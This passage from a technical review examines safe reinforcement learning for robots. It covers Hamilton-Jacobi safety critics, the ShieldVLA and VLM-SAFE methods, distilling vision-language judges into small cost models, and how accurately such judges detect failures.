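| Safety margin of the frame | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Summed future cost | 4.05 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Hamilton-Jacobi value | −0.298 | −0.42 | −0.5 |

The first frame has the best margin of the three, but the critic still assigns it a negative value two steps before the breakage. Unlike the summed cost, this value also varies among safe states, so it can distinguish safe actions by how much clearance they leave. However, a single false alarm from the judge can lower the minimum for every earlier step.

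The meaning of a negative value depends on which action the robot is assumed to take next. In the theory, the robot takes the best available action, so a negative value means that nothing it does can prevent the failure. Tayal and Nambi follow the theory on their two household tasks, where the critic can compare all 20 discrete actions. On their other three tasks, the actions are continuous, and the robot is assumed to take the action its current policy would choose. A negative value then means only that the current policy would lead to a violation, and braking might still save the glass. This makes the critic more cautious than the theory, at least until the policy learns to brake.

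Chance events weaken the guarantee in the opposite direction because the update averages over possible next states. If an action has an 80% chance of leading to a value of 0.3 and a 20% chance of leading to −0.5, the average is 0.14, so the action counts as safe despite the 20% risk of breaking the glass.

### How far ahead the warning reaches

Discounting also limits how early the critic can warn. Suppose the forearm takes longer to reach the glass, with a margin of 0.8 at each extra step and still no way to stop. Continuing backwards from the table's first state, the values are −0.188, −0.089, −0.0004 and +0.080. The last value is positive, so even a perfectly trained critic scores the state six steps before the breakage as safe, although the breakage is already unavoidable.

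A higher γ moves this limit further back from the failure. If the margin is 0.8 until a failure, where it drops to −0.5, the value is negative for the last 9 steps before the failure at γ = 0.95 and for the last 48 at γ = 0.99. Tayal and Nambi use 0.95 on TurtleBot-Nav, where ten steps take one second, and 0.99 on their other tasks. About a second's warning is probably enough for a small robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second, but it would be short for a heavy one.

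The value that Tayal and Nambi define doesn't have this limit. It is the smallest γᵗℓ along the trajectory, which is −0.405, −0.45 and −0.5 for the three states. Multiplying by γᵗ moves a negative number closer to zero but never makes it positive, so the warning would reach back any distance. But the update they train with converges to a different value. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general gap in earlier work, which either guaranteed convergence or kept the exact sign. It derives an update for continuous-time systems that does both.

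A simple step-by-step counterpart would be Q = min(ℓ, γ × next Q), but it would not work as a direct replacement. A robot that stays safe forever would score 0, because γᵗℓ shrinks towards zero as t grows. Any rule that requires a score above a positive threshold, such as 0.05, would then treat every safe state as unsafe.

The speed of learning may matter more than the discount. With a one-step update, a failure first affects only the estimate for the state just before it, and many more updates are needed before it affects a state 50 steps earlier. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, measured the consequences on a simulated humanoid robot, using margins computed from its posture and its distance to obstacles. They disturbed the robot at the start of each episode and measured how much of the time before a failure remained when the critic first gave a warning. After 2,000 training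 steps, the critic trained with the discounted one-step update first warned with about 22% of that time left on all three tasks. It also scored 49–60% of the states that led to a failure as safe.

The alternative takes the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps, about 100 on average, before using the critic's own estimate. This critic's warnings came with 98–100% of the time left, and it rated 0.2–6.5% of the doomed states as safe. A one-step version without the discount term did about as badly as the discounted one, which suggests the slow backward spread was the main cause of the poor results.

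The multi-step critic's advantage over the one-step critic shrank on the physical robot but didn't disappear. When Chen and colleagues threw balls at the robot, the multi-step critic warned with 74% of the time left and the one-step critic with 14%. When they pushed it, the figures were 81% and 62%. A critic with an average lookahead of two steps did slightly better than either in the pushing test, at 84%. They suspect that noisy body sensors make distant outcomes hard to predict.

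### The critic in ShieldVLA

Tayal and Nambi's ShieldVLA trains a Hamilton-Jacobi critic on margins from the VLM judge. The critic is a separate network from the policy. An image encoder turns the camera frame into a list of numbers, and a small head combines this list with the action and outputs one value. On TurtleBot-Nav, the encoder is EfficientNet-B0, a compact pretrained network whose weights stay fixed. It outputs 1,280 numbers per frame, and the action adds two more, forward speed and turning rate. The head has two hidden layers of 512 units and roughly 0.9 million weights, compared with about 8 billion in the judge. On the household tasks, the critic reuses the policy's image encoder, again with fixed weights.

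A single frame doesn't show how fast the robot is moving. This does little harm in these tasks, because the toy car's speed is constant and the actions of the TurtleBot and the tabletop arm are velocity commands. For a heavy robot that needs a metre to stop, the critic would need several frames or a speed reading.

Training alternates between the critic and the policy. As the policy drives, the program stores each step in a replay buffer, which holds up to 500,000 past steps on most of the tasks. The critic then trains on random samples from the buffer, using the discounted update. Old samples are useful because violations become rare as the policy improves, and the policy's learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses only the latest batch of experience. The "next Q" in the target comes from a second copy of the network, so that the target doesn't shift as quickly as the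 critic's estimates. At each update, the second copy's weights move 0.5% of the way towards those of the main copy (0.1% on TurtleBot-Nav).

For the tabletop arm, Tayal and Nambi train two critics and use the more pessimistic estimate in the training target. A policy that maximizes a critic's value will tend to choose actions whose safety the critic has overestimated, and two critics are less likely to both overestimate the same action.

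The listed settings imply very different amounts of critic training for the two tasks. On TurtleBot-Nav, the critic gets four updates after every 64 robot steps, or 750,000 updates over 12 million steps. On household navigation, it also gets four updates per batch, but each batch appears to hold 1,024 × 128 = 131,072 steps, so it gets only about 460 updates over 15 million steps. Chen and colleagues found that one-step warnings came late after 2,000 updates, more than four times as many. If the listed settings are right, the household critic may be closer to a classifier of the present frame than to a predictor of the future.

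### Switching between reward and recovery

An ordinary Lagrangian method subtracts a cost penalty from the reward, and both pull on the policy throughout training. ShieldVLA uses the critic as a gate instead. For each frame the program computes the critic's value for the policy's average action and compares it with a threshold δ:

- if Q > δ, the policy learns from the task reward alone
- if Q ≤ δ, the policy learns only to raise Q

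The second rule works because the critic is a differentiable function of the action. Suppose the policy drives towards the cylinder at 0.8 metres per second and Q is −0.2. If the critic's derivative shows that a slightly lower speed would raise Q, the update shifts the policy towards a lower speed in similar frames. Nobody has to program or demonstrate a recovery manoeuvre. But the quality of the recovery depends on the slope of Q with respect to actions, which can be poor even when the critic ranks states well.

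The method still has a budget and a multiplier. A coefficient β sets the strength of the recovery update, and it rises or falls by the same rule as the Lagrange multiplier. β affects what the policy learns only on frames that the gate has flagged.

After training, Tayal and Nambi discard the critic and run the policy alone. Nakamura and colleagues keep their critic running and let it override the robot whenever the critic's value falls below zero. They report 63.6% fewer safety failures than with the imitation-trained policy alone. An override can catch a mistake that training didn't remove, but the critic must run fast enough to keep up with the robot and remain accurate wherever the robot goes.

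### Results on five simulated tasks

Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA (the Lagrangian method described earlier) and with fine-tuning that ignored safety. All the policies started from the same pretrained model, and each ran for 200 evaluation episodes per task. Each cell below gives the violation-free success rate, then the average cost per episode.

| Task | No safety term | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
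|---|---|---|---|
| Toy driving (Dubins-VL) | 0.08 / 45.7 | 0.22 / 2.66 | 0.32 / 1.3 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 0.30 / 22.2 | 0.34 / 14.6 | 0.54 / 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 0.45 / 13.2 | 0.59 / 1.82 | 0.68 / 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 0.15 / 14.1 | 0.34 / 8.98 | 0.49 / 5.50 |
| Tabletop reaching | 0.10 / 45.0 | 0.34 / 13.4 | 0.45 / 3.50 |

On every task, ShieldVLA had a lower cost than SafeVLA and a higher success rate, by 0.13 on average. On household navigation, VisionCBF, an earlier method by Tayal and others, had a lower cost (1.22) but succeeded in only 24% of episodes. On three of the five tasks, however, more than half of ShieldVLA's episodes ended without a safe success.

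Three training runs with different random seeds gave standard deviations of 0.03–0.05 in success and 0.23–0.74 in cost. Most of the gaps are much larger than these deviations. But the cost gap on household navigation is only 0.38, against a standard deviation of 0.23, and SafeVLA has only one figure per task, so repeating the experiment could plausibly reverse that gap.

The average cost also exceeded the training budget on two tasks. It was 3.50 against a budget of 2.0 on tabletop reaching, and 6.90 against a budget of 3.0 on TurtleBot-Nav, although TurtleBot-Nav's evaluation episodes could last four times as long as its training episodes. The gate changes when the policy learns about safety, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within the budget.

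Tayal and Nambi tested the gate's contribution on TurtleBot-Nav by replacing it with a penalty of λ × max(0, −Q), while keeping the critic and the judge's scores. Success fell from 0.54 to 0.33, and cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80. They conclude that the gain over SafeVLA comes from the gate and not from the critic alone.

That holds for success but hardly for cost. SafeVLA had a success rate of 0.34 and a cost of 14.6 on this task. Using the new critic as a penalty left the success rate about the same and cut the cost to 7.80, which is nearly nine-tenths of the total reduction. Adding the gate then produced most of the gain in success. The comparison is also narrow, because the penalty is zero wherever Q is positive, so neither version discourages the policy in clearly safe states. They differ mainly in states with a negative Q, where the penalty version keeps pursuing the reward and the gated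 version stops. Dropping the reward in those states seems to help, though this was only one task.

### Loose ends in the ShieldVLA paper

Tayal and Nambi write that the critic's target for the last step of an episode is the full margin ℓ, but their printed formula gives (1 − γ)ℓ. If the glass chain ended at the third state, that formula would give values of −0.05, −0.015 and +0.067 for the third, second and first states, so the first state's value would no longer be negative.

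The effect is larger at γ = 0.99. In tabletop reaching, an episode ends when the arm touches the cylinder, and a contact with a margin of −0.5 would have a target of −0.005. An arm that safely reaches its goal with a margin of 2 would also have too small a target, 0.02. That is below the task's threshold of 0.08, so the gate would treat the goal as a place to escape from. The robot does reach its goals, so a misprint is more likely than a faulty program, but anyone reimplementing the method should use the full margin.

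Tayal and Nambi's headline result is an average cost reduction of 57% relative to SafeVLA. Their text describes the toy driving cost as zero, but their results table gives 1.3, which lowers the average reduction to about 47%. The toy driving success rate is 0.32 in the main results but 0.37 in the threshold test at the same default setting. They also describe the TurtleBot-Nav results in an appendix as a run with δ = 0, while their settings list δ = 0.1. These discrepancies would not overturn the comparison with SafeVLA, but they make the exact size of the differences uncertain.

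They also don't explain how the recovery update works on the household tasks. The formula shifts the policy's average action, but in these tasks the policy chooses among 20 separate commands, such as "rotate left" and "open the gripper", which have no average. An implementation could instead raise the probability of high-value commands, but that would be a different update from the published one.

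All five tasks run in simulators, and Tayal and Nambi leave tests on a physical robot to future work.

### A judge's score inside a world model

For simulated driving, *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead distils the judge's score into a small predictor. This predictor is part of a world model, a network that learns to predict what will follow a sequence of actions. The large model isn't needed during policy training or driving.

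The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, receives the car's front-camera image and speed. Its prompt describes a scale from 1.0 for an empty road down to 0.0–0.1 for an imminent crash or a blocked view, with 0.3 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian in the car's lane. Qu and colleagues collected recordings from already trained driving agents and had the judge score them once. They then trained a DreamerV3-type world model on the scored recordings. From its internal summary of the scene, the world model predicts the next image, the reward, the simulator's cost and the judge's safety score. It can therefore simulate 16 steps of driving and predict a safety score for each, even in situations absent from the recordings.

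The predictor is a cost classifier because it scores only the state it is given. Any foresight comes from the world model's imagined steps, so the warning depends on how accurate those steps are. If the world model fails to predict that a cyclist will swerve, the predictor will score a future without the swerve.

The judge and the student also receive different images. The judge scores the view through the windscreen, while the world model receives a bird's-eye picture of 128 × 128 pixels with the planned route and the other cars' intentions drawn in. The student's input can therefore include a car approaching from behind, which the judge's view doesn't show. Fog and brake lights affect the judge's score but probably don't appear in the bird's-eye picture, so the student has to predict the score without that information.

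Like ShieldVLA's critic, the predictor controls how much the policy learns from reward, but it does so gradually. Each recorded action gets a weight in training:

weight = (ε + (1 − ε) × safety score) × exp(kA)

Here A is the action's advantage, or how much more reward the action is expected to bring than is typical for that state. The constant k sets how strongly the advantage counts, and ε keeps the weight from reaching zero. If ε = 0.1, for example, the first factor is 0.91 for a safety score of 0.9 and 0.28 for a score of 0.2, so the policy learns from reward about a third as strongly in the dangerous state as in the safe one.

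Qu and colleagues prove that this factor is the same for every action in a given state, so it can't favour braking over accelerating. A separate critic has to provide the pressure towards safer actions. It sums the simulator's costs for collision risk, closeness to other cars and leaving the lane, and feeds a Lagrangian penalty. The VLM's knowledge therefore plays a smaller role here than in ShieldVLA, where the judge's margins determine the direction of the recovery update.

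It is also less clear how much the imagined scores affect the policy. Qu and colleagues say the policy learns from imagined driving with predicted safety scores, but the policy loss in their paper averages over the recorded trajectories, which the judge has already labeled.

The judge's safety scores generally fell as the simulator's cost rose, but they could remain high when a crash was imminent or had already happened. Qu and colleagues point out that their expert drivers rarely crashed and that many of the recorded accidents were rear-end collisions, which a front camera can't show. They capped the safety score at 0.4 whenever the simulator's cost exceeded 0.9. Under the illustrative ε above, a score of 0.4 still leaves the reward update at 46% of full strength during a collision. The cap also depends on the simulator's cost, so someone working from real driving logs would need another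 measure of danger.

To measure what the VLM adds, Qu and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had the world model and the Lagrangian penalty but no safety score. They ran ten driving tasks and reported the results in six groups.

| Task group | Cost without the score | Cost with the score | Share of routes completed with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-lane road | 21.59 | 18.75 | 0.20 |
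| Lane merge | 2.64 | 2.48 | 0.26 |
| Left turn | 3.81 | 1.76 | 0.52 |
| Navigation | 46.39 | 42.12 | 0.01 |
| Right turn | 3.67 | 2.78 | 0.19 |
| Roundabout | 4.09 | 3.65 | 0.08 |

The cost fell in all six groups, which is unlikely to be chance, but several of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. The largest relative drop, for left turns, is from a baseline of 3.81 ± 3.23. The driving score (total reward per episode) rose in four groups and fell in two, most clearly in navigation, from 603 to 492.

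VLM-SAFE had the lowest cost of the five methods in three of the six groups, but the highest on right turns. Its completion rates were low. It completed 20% of the four-lane routes and 19% of the right turns, compared with 59% and 60% for Conservative Q-Learning, a general method for learning from recorded data. An episode ends when the car leaves the road, so a low total cost can partly reflect a short drive. When Qu and colleagues increased the number of other vehicles on the four-lane road from 50 to 150, VLM-SAFE's driving score fell by 48%, compared with 59% for FOSP, another safe-learning method that uses a world model. They do not report costs for the denser traffic, so this test does not show whether the driving stayed safe.

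These experiments lack a control that replaces each safety score with the average score. The safety score only reduces how much the policy learns from reward, and a fixed reduction in every state might also make the car more cautious. The control would show whether the VLM's judgment of particular scenes matters. Qu and colleagues also don't report how closely the predictor's scores match the judge's on recorded or imagined frames, so a weak result could come from the judge, the small predictor or the world model's imagination.

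## What does distillation save, and what does the student lose?

Training a student makes sense only if it runs much faster than the judge and still gives nearly the same scores. The most detailed comparison comes from related work on rewards. *ROBOALIGN-R1* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distilled a judge with 8 billion parameters into a student with 98 million that scores predicted videos of robots. The student's scores serve as a reward for the video world model that generates the videos, not as a safety cost, so the paper's speed figures apply to cost models better than its agreement figures do.

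### A judge and a student for robot videos

The judge gives each video up to 3 points for following the instruction, 2 for completing the task and 2 for obeying physics. It gives up to 1 point each for consistency between actions and outcomes, smoothness over time and realistic contact. A video of an arm knocking over a wine glass could earn full marks for contact, because that point depends only on whether the contact looks natural.

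Wu and colleagues made the judge by fine-tuning an open VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 10,000 scored pairs of videos and instructions. Half of the videos came from video generators, and most of the others were real recordings that the team had damaged, for example by shuffling frames. Fine-tuning took about 31 minutes on eight GPUs. To score a video, the judge receives the starting image and eight sampled frames, writes out its reasoning, and gives the six scores. This takes about 2.8 seconds.

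The student takes eight frames and the instruction as input but generates no text. A pretrained vision transformer (ViT), a common type of image network, encodes each frame separately, and the student averages the eight encodings. A small text network encodes the instruction. Three more layers turn the combined encodings into six scores between 0 and 1. The whole calculation takes about 20 milliseconds.

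The student learns from the judge's scores, rescaled to the same range, with the Huber loss. If e is the difference between the two scores, the loss for each dimension is

e²/2 if |e| ≤ 0.5, and 0.5(|e| − 0.25) otherwise

The loss treats small errors as squared error would, but gives large ones less weight. This limits the effect of occasional bad labels from the judge, but it also weakens the correction when the student misses a hazard, since that is a large error too. If the judge scores a frame 1.0 for danger and the student gives 0.1, the gradient on the student's output has magnitude 0.5, compared with 0.9 under half the squared error.

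Wu and colleagues compared four students by the Pearson correlation between each student's scores and the judge's. This correlation is 1 when the paired scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

| Student | Correlation with the judge | Time per video |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, no video | 0.52 | 4 ms |
| ResNet-50, an older image network | 0.79 | 13 ms |
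| ViT with fixed weights | 0.84 | 18 ms |
| ViT with its last four blocks trained | 0.88 | 20 ms |

Training part of the image network raised the correlation by 0.04 and barely reduced speed. Most of the systems described earlier keep their image encoders fixed, so this is an easy change to try.

The row without video is the most informative. Its correlation of 0.52 means that the instruction alone accounts for about 27% of the variation in the judge's scores (0.52 squared), presumably because some tasks usually go better than others. The full student accounts for 77%. If the instruction explains no more than 27%, the full student explains about 69% of the remaining variation, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.83 among videos with the same instruction. This lower correlation is the relevant one for a robot learning a single task.

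Randomness in the judge also limits how closely any student can match it. Wu and colleagues ran the judge five times on 50 test videos, and its correlation with human scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.91. They don't report how closely two runs agreed. If two runs correlated at 0.8, even a perfect student could reach a correlation of only about 0.89 with a single run, so a result of 0.88 would be close to the best possible.

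### How much time a student saves

In Wu and colleagues' example, each training step requires scores for 16 videos. Over 1,000 steps, the student takes about 320 seconds (just over five minutes) to score them. The judge takes about 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) if it scores the videos one at a time, or 12,000 seconds (about 3.3 hours) with four copies working in parallel. Some of these figures are estimates. The 320 seconds, for example, is 16,000 videos multiplied by 20 milliseconds each.

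The comparison leaves out the time the judge spends labelling the student's training data. If the judge first labels 10,000 videos, which takes 28,000 seconds, a single run takes about 28,300 seconds in total, only 37% less than using the judge throughout. Distillation saves much more time when the student scores far more examples than the judge labelled, either in a longer run or over many experiments.

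Robot policies are a much better case in this respect. For TurtleBot-Nav, Tayal and Nambi used the judge to label 25,600 frames in 26 minutes on eight GPUs, or roughly 16 frames per second. They trained the policy for 12 million steps, or 469 steps for every labelled frame. The table estimates how long the judge would take to label every training step at that rate for each of their five tasks, and compares this with the training times they report, also on eight GPUs.

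| Task | Training steps | Reported training time | Time to judge every step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy driving | 2 million | 0.5 hours | 34 hours | 68 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 12 million | 8 hours | 203 hours (8.5 days) | 25 |
| Household navigation | 15 million | 50 hours | 254 hours | 5 |
| Household fetching | 25 million | 85 hours | 423 hours | 5 |
| Tabletop reaching | 15 million | 24 hours | 254 hours | 11 |

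The ratio varies so much because the rest of the training is slower in some tasks than in others. Household training is already slow, so judging every step would take only five times as long as the existing run. In toy driving, judging would take up nearly all of the training time.

A student like the one in *ROBOALIGN-R1* processes 50 videos, or 400 frames, per second on one GPU. It would take a little over eight hours to process 12 million frames on one GPU, or about an hour on eight, compared with 8.5 days. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different GPUs. Labelling would add 26 minutes.

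Switching to a smaller judge saves far less time than distillation does. The 2-billion-parameter version of Tayal and Nambi's judge took 20 minutes to label the frames that the 8-billion-parameter version labelled in 26.

It is unclear how the paper's own system avoids the 203 hours. The paper says in one place that the judge runs during rollouts and in another that it runs beforehand, but neither account explains how every new frame got a margin.

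On a physical robot, the delay before each answer matters more than the number of answers per second, and batching improves only the number per second. Tayal and Nambi's judge used about half a second of GPU time per frame in bulk labelling, but they quote about 2 seconds per frame for a small rescoring job. A student that answers in 20 milliseconds would fit into the 40-millisecond control step of the racing car described earlier, if the car's computer were as fast as a data-centre GPU.

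### What average agreement hides

A cost model could have a correlation above 0.88 with the judge and still be useless because it misses every hazard. Suppose the judge's danger scores for ordinary frames are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, and 1% of frames show a real hazard, which the judge scores at 0.9. Suppose also that the student reproduces every ordinary score exactly but gives every hazard a score of 0.3, the ordinary average. The student's correlation with the judge is then about 0.945.

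Simple agreement with the judge is no better as a measure. If the judge flags 100 frames in 10,000, a student that never raises an alarm agrees with it 99% of the time, while a student that catches 60 of the flagged frames and raises 50 false alarms agrees 99.1% of the time. Rare errors matter especially for a critic that tracks the worst future margin. Tayal and Nambi note that their judge's errors on the most dangerous frames determine which states count as safe.

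The student is also more likely to reverse the judge's verdict on frames near the alarm threshold. If the student's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5, it will reverse the verdict on about 31% of frames that the judge scores at 0.55 and almost none that the judge scores at 0.9. A robot working close to a wine glass may record many frames near the threshold, even if such frames are a small part of the test set.

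The student can also get the scale wrong while keeping the order right. Halving every score changes neither Pearson correlation nor AUROC. Wu and colleagues used correlation to choose which version of the student to keep. This was reasonable for their purpose because their training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), cancels out the overall scale. It generates several videos, subtracts the group's average reward from each video's reward, and divides the result by the group's spread. A safety budget isn't normalised this way, so halving the scores would loosen it, as in the six-frame example earlier.

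Ordinary regression tends to compress scores because a student that minimises squared error moves uncertain predictions towards the average. Suppose the judge's average score is 0.2 and the student's scores are linearly related to the judge's, with a correlation of 0.88. The student will then give frames that the judge scores at 0.9 an average score of about 0.74. Its total over the training frames will still match the judge's, because it overrates mild frames by as much in total as it underrates severe ones, but its total for an unusually dangerous episode will be too low.

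Wu and colleagues also report mean squared error, which would reveal errors of scale, but its units are unclear. It is 0.096 for the best student and 0.421 for the one without video. On a scale from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 every time would give an error of at most 0.25, so the reported errors are probably summed over several dimensions or calculated on the original point scales.

The student also loses the order of the frames, because the program averages the eight frame encodings. The student as described must therefore give the same scores to a video of an arm approaching a glass and to the same frames in reverse, where the arm withdraws. The judge receives the frames in sequence and can tell the two apart. One of the six scores measures smoothness over time, and some of the training videos contain reversed segments, so the student's smoothness scores ought to be less accurate, but a single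 overall correlation can't show whether they are. A cost model that receives several frames should keep them in order, for example by joining their encodings end to end.

Agreement can also be high because the judge and student make the same mistake. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that eight evenly spaced frames may miss a momentary contact. In a ten-second video, the frames are about 1.25 seconds apart, so a contact lasting a quarter of a second has roughly a one-in-five chance of being captured. If no frame captures it, both models can score the video as contact-free.

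An engineer can easily check for these problems by collecting several hundred frames that the judge flagged, counting how many the student also flags for each hazard, repeating the count for frames close to the threshold, and comparing the two models' total cost per episode. To measure the effect on the finished policy, the engineer would also have to train one policy on the judge's scores and another on the student's. *ROBOALIGN-R1* compares its student's reward only with pixel-based rewards, so its good results don't show how much the distillation lost.

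### Asking the judge less often

Keeping the judge and querying it less often avoids the student's errors. There are several ways to do this, suited to different kinds of hazard.

*CATNAV* (Potnis, Affonso and colleagues, 2026) caches risk scores for a four-legged robot that walks along footpaths and through buildings. A CLIP encoder turns each camera frame into a list of 768 numbers, and the program measures the distance between that list and those of the frames it has stored. If the nearest one is close enough, the program reuses the stored risk scores, averaging over several neighbours. Otherwise it sends the frame to Gemini 3.0 Flash, which lists the objects in view with a risk score for each, and the program stores the answer.

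The main result, 85.7% fewer queries, matches the drop from 0.042 to 0.006 scene queries per second when Potnis and colleagues raised the distance threshold from 0.1 to 0.55, with five neighbours in both cases. The saving therefore comes from treating more scenes as alike. The stricter threshold requires a cosine similarity of about 0.995, and the looser one only 0.85. Even the stricter setting used about 2% of the queries that a fixed rate of two per second would need. These counts exclude queries in which the VLM chooses between possible paths. In the looser setting, the robot made 157 of those and only 9 scene queries.

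The cache works for navigation partly because it stores a list of objects. A separate segmentation network finds those objects in each new image, and a depth camera measures where they are, so the robot can detect that it is getting closer to a bench. A cache of danger scores for whole frames would do much worse, because CLIP gives nearly identical embeddings to images of a forearm 2 and 20 centimetres from a glass. The program would probably reuse the safe frame's score for the dangerous one.

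New objects are a weakness in either case. If someone puts a wine glass on the counter after the VLM has listed what is there, the image may change too little to trigger a new query. The glass is then missing from the list, and *CATNAV* assigns zero cost to any pixel without a confident label. Caching is enough when a new hazard comes with a visibly different scene, such as when a path turns to mud, but it is a poor choice for small objects in a familiar kitchen.

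**Reusing one judged frame.** *RECAST* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2026) has a VLM judge one frame from a walking robot's camera, without waiting for the scene to look new. The VLM scores the terrain and objects and names the gaps the robot could pass through. The frame is one to three seconds old by the time the robot acts on the answer, so faster networks find the same surfaces and objects in the current image, and the program attaches the old scores to their new positions. The program rejects any path that the current map shows to be unsafe, even if the older map favoured it.

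Reusing a risk score between VLM judgments works for a pedestrian who keeps walking, because the detector updates the pedestrian's position while the score stays the same. It fails when an object's movement should change its score. The detector gives the same label to a glass in the middle of a table and a glass half over the edge, so the old score stays in place until the VLM judges another frame. The detector also searches only for objects that the VLM has flagged, so a new kind of obstacle can go unnoticed for a few seconds. Cho and colleagues report a collision rate 9.6 percentage points lower than the strongest earlier method in simulation and 14.3 points lower on a real robot, but those figures are for the whole system and don't isolate the effect of reuse.

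Both systems use the VLM while the robot is operating, and neither trains a policy by reinforcement learning. The same methods could label training frames, but the segmentation or detection network would have to process millions of images, which reduces the saving.

**Querying every few steps** is the simplest option, and the ratios in the table above show how often an engineer could query. With another eight GPUs for the judge, tabletop reaching could have a label for every eleventh frame without lengthening the run. The arm takes 50 steps per second, so the labels would be 0.22 seconds apart. That is probably enough for slow reaching, but a fast swing could still go unlabelled.

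For TurtleBot-Nav, the same arrangement gives one label every 25 steps. This robot takes ten steps per second and can travel at 1 metre per second, so it could cover 2.5 metres between labels. The simulated obstacle is 1.2 metres across and not solid, so the robot could enter and leave it without the judge scoring any frame of the violation. A student that scores every frame is much more useful here than the judge, even if its scores are slightly worse.

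Sparse queries are enough for the Lagrange multiplier, however, because it depends only on average cost. Suppose a batch contains 10,000 frames and the judge would call 5% of them unsafe. A random sample of 100 frames estimates that share with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and averaging over several batches reduces the error further. The judge's scores on the sampled frames could set the multiplier while the student supplies the cost of each step. A student with compressed scores then couldn't loosen the budget unnoticed. The sample has to be random because sampling at a fixed interval can line up with a repeated movement and miss the same moment every time.

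## How accurate are the judge's labels, and what do their errors do to the policy?

Setting the multiplier from the judge's scores keeps the student's errors out of the budget, but not the judge's. The judge can make a careful robot appear to exceed its budget by flagging harmless frames, or a careless one appear to stay within it by missing contacts. Tayal and Nambi checked their judge's labels on two tasks, and most of the results were close to chance.

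### Label checks in the ShieldVLA paper

For TurtleBot-Nav, Tayal and Nambi sampled 160 robot poses, with extra weight on dangerous ones, and measured how well the judge's scores ranked the frames before contact. They tested two sizes of judge, each with the original five rubrics and with the two that the rewriting loop added.

| AUROC before contact | Five rubrics | Seven rubrics |
|---|---|---|
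| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.512 | 0.608 |

If half of the 160 frames were unsafe, the score of a judge that guessed would have a standard error of about 0.046, so guessing could easily produce a score anywhere from 0.41 to 0.59. Only the larger judge with seven rubrics scored outside that range. Its score of 0.608 is probably too high, because Tayal and Nambi measured the improvement on the same set of frames that the loop had searched for wrongly ordered pairs.

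The test was hard because the published algorithm limits it to poses with a true margin between −0.25 and 0.25, presumably in metres, where the robot is always close to the obstacle's boundary. A judge could fail this test and still distinguish a robot two metres away from one about to collide.

It is also unclear which labels the policy learned from. The appendix describes the seven-rubric prompt as the best version, but the main text gives the five-rubric prompt as the default for this task. With five rubrics, the 8B judge's AUROC was 0.512.

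The other check used 9,344 frames from 200 episodes of household navigation (the Safety-CHORES benchmark). The AUROC was 0.539 for the 2B judge and 0.548 for the 8B judge. These scores are very little evidence about accuracy on individual frames, because the only ground truth was one binary label per episode, copied to every frame.

An AUROC of 0.548 could come from an excellent judge or a nearly useless one. If 10% of the frames in unsafe episodes are dangerous and a perfect judge flags exactly those, a random frame from an unsafe episode outranks a random frame from a safe episode 10% of the time and ties with it otherwise. Ties count as half, so the perfect judge's AUROC is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. A judge could score higher by recognising cluttered rooms, where accidents are more common, without detecting any particular hazard.

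Tayal and Nambi also report the rank correlation between the judge's severity scores and the total cost of the episode. This correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.094 for the 2B judge and 0.272 for the 8B judge. The larger figure is probably not due to chance, since the standard error is only about 0.07 even if each episode counts as a single observation. But it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in ranks, and the judge could have produced it by recognising cluttered rooms.

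### Eleven models as failure detectors

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, ran a clearer test with a true label for each frame. To train a Hamilton-Jacobi critic that takes its safety rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the wine bottle", they needed labels showing when the robot had broken the rule.

A VLA carried out tabletop tasks in a simulator, producing 5,000 recorded trajectories, 88.6% of which contained a violation. Eleven VLMs then judged frames from these recordings. For each frame, they received an outside view, a view from the robot's wrist and the rule. A frame counted as a failure if the arm, an object it held or an object it had pushed was touching the forbidden item, or if that item had toppled. The single-frame test had 250 failures and 250 safe frames, and simulator logs provided the correct answers. The table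 shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Failures caught | Safe frames flagged | Pairs correct | Windows correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 4.8% | 57.8% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 8.8% | 65.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 22.4% | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 5.2% | 52.6% | 36.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 64.4% | 50.0% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 31.5% |

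Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest single-frame accuracy at 75.8%, but missed 44% of the failures. The failures were contacts and toppled objects, which should be easier to recognise than an arm that is about to hit something. Five of the eleven models caught fewer than 10% of failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught the most, but also flagged nearly two-thirds of the safe frames.

Qwen3-VL-8B, the judge Tayal and Nambi use, labeled all 500 frames "not failure". Its rubric scores could still be useful, because a model can give a higher CONTACT score to a bottle in the gripper than to one across the table, even if it labels both "not failure". But the result suggests that an engineer should check this model before using it for yes-or-no labels.

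In the pairs test, each model had to choose the safer of two frames. Half of the 500 pairs contained one failure and one safe frame. The others contained two safe frames, where more clearance counted as safer, or two failures, where contact counted as less serious than a toppled object. Five models were right exactly half the time. Only two of the eleven models did better on pairs than on single frames, and by no more than 2 percentage points, even though comparisons are supposed to be easier for a judge than absolute scores. The two accuracies aren't strictly comparable, because the pairs test included finer distinctions.

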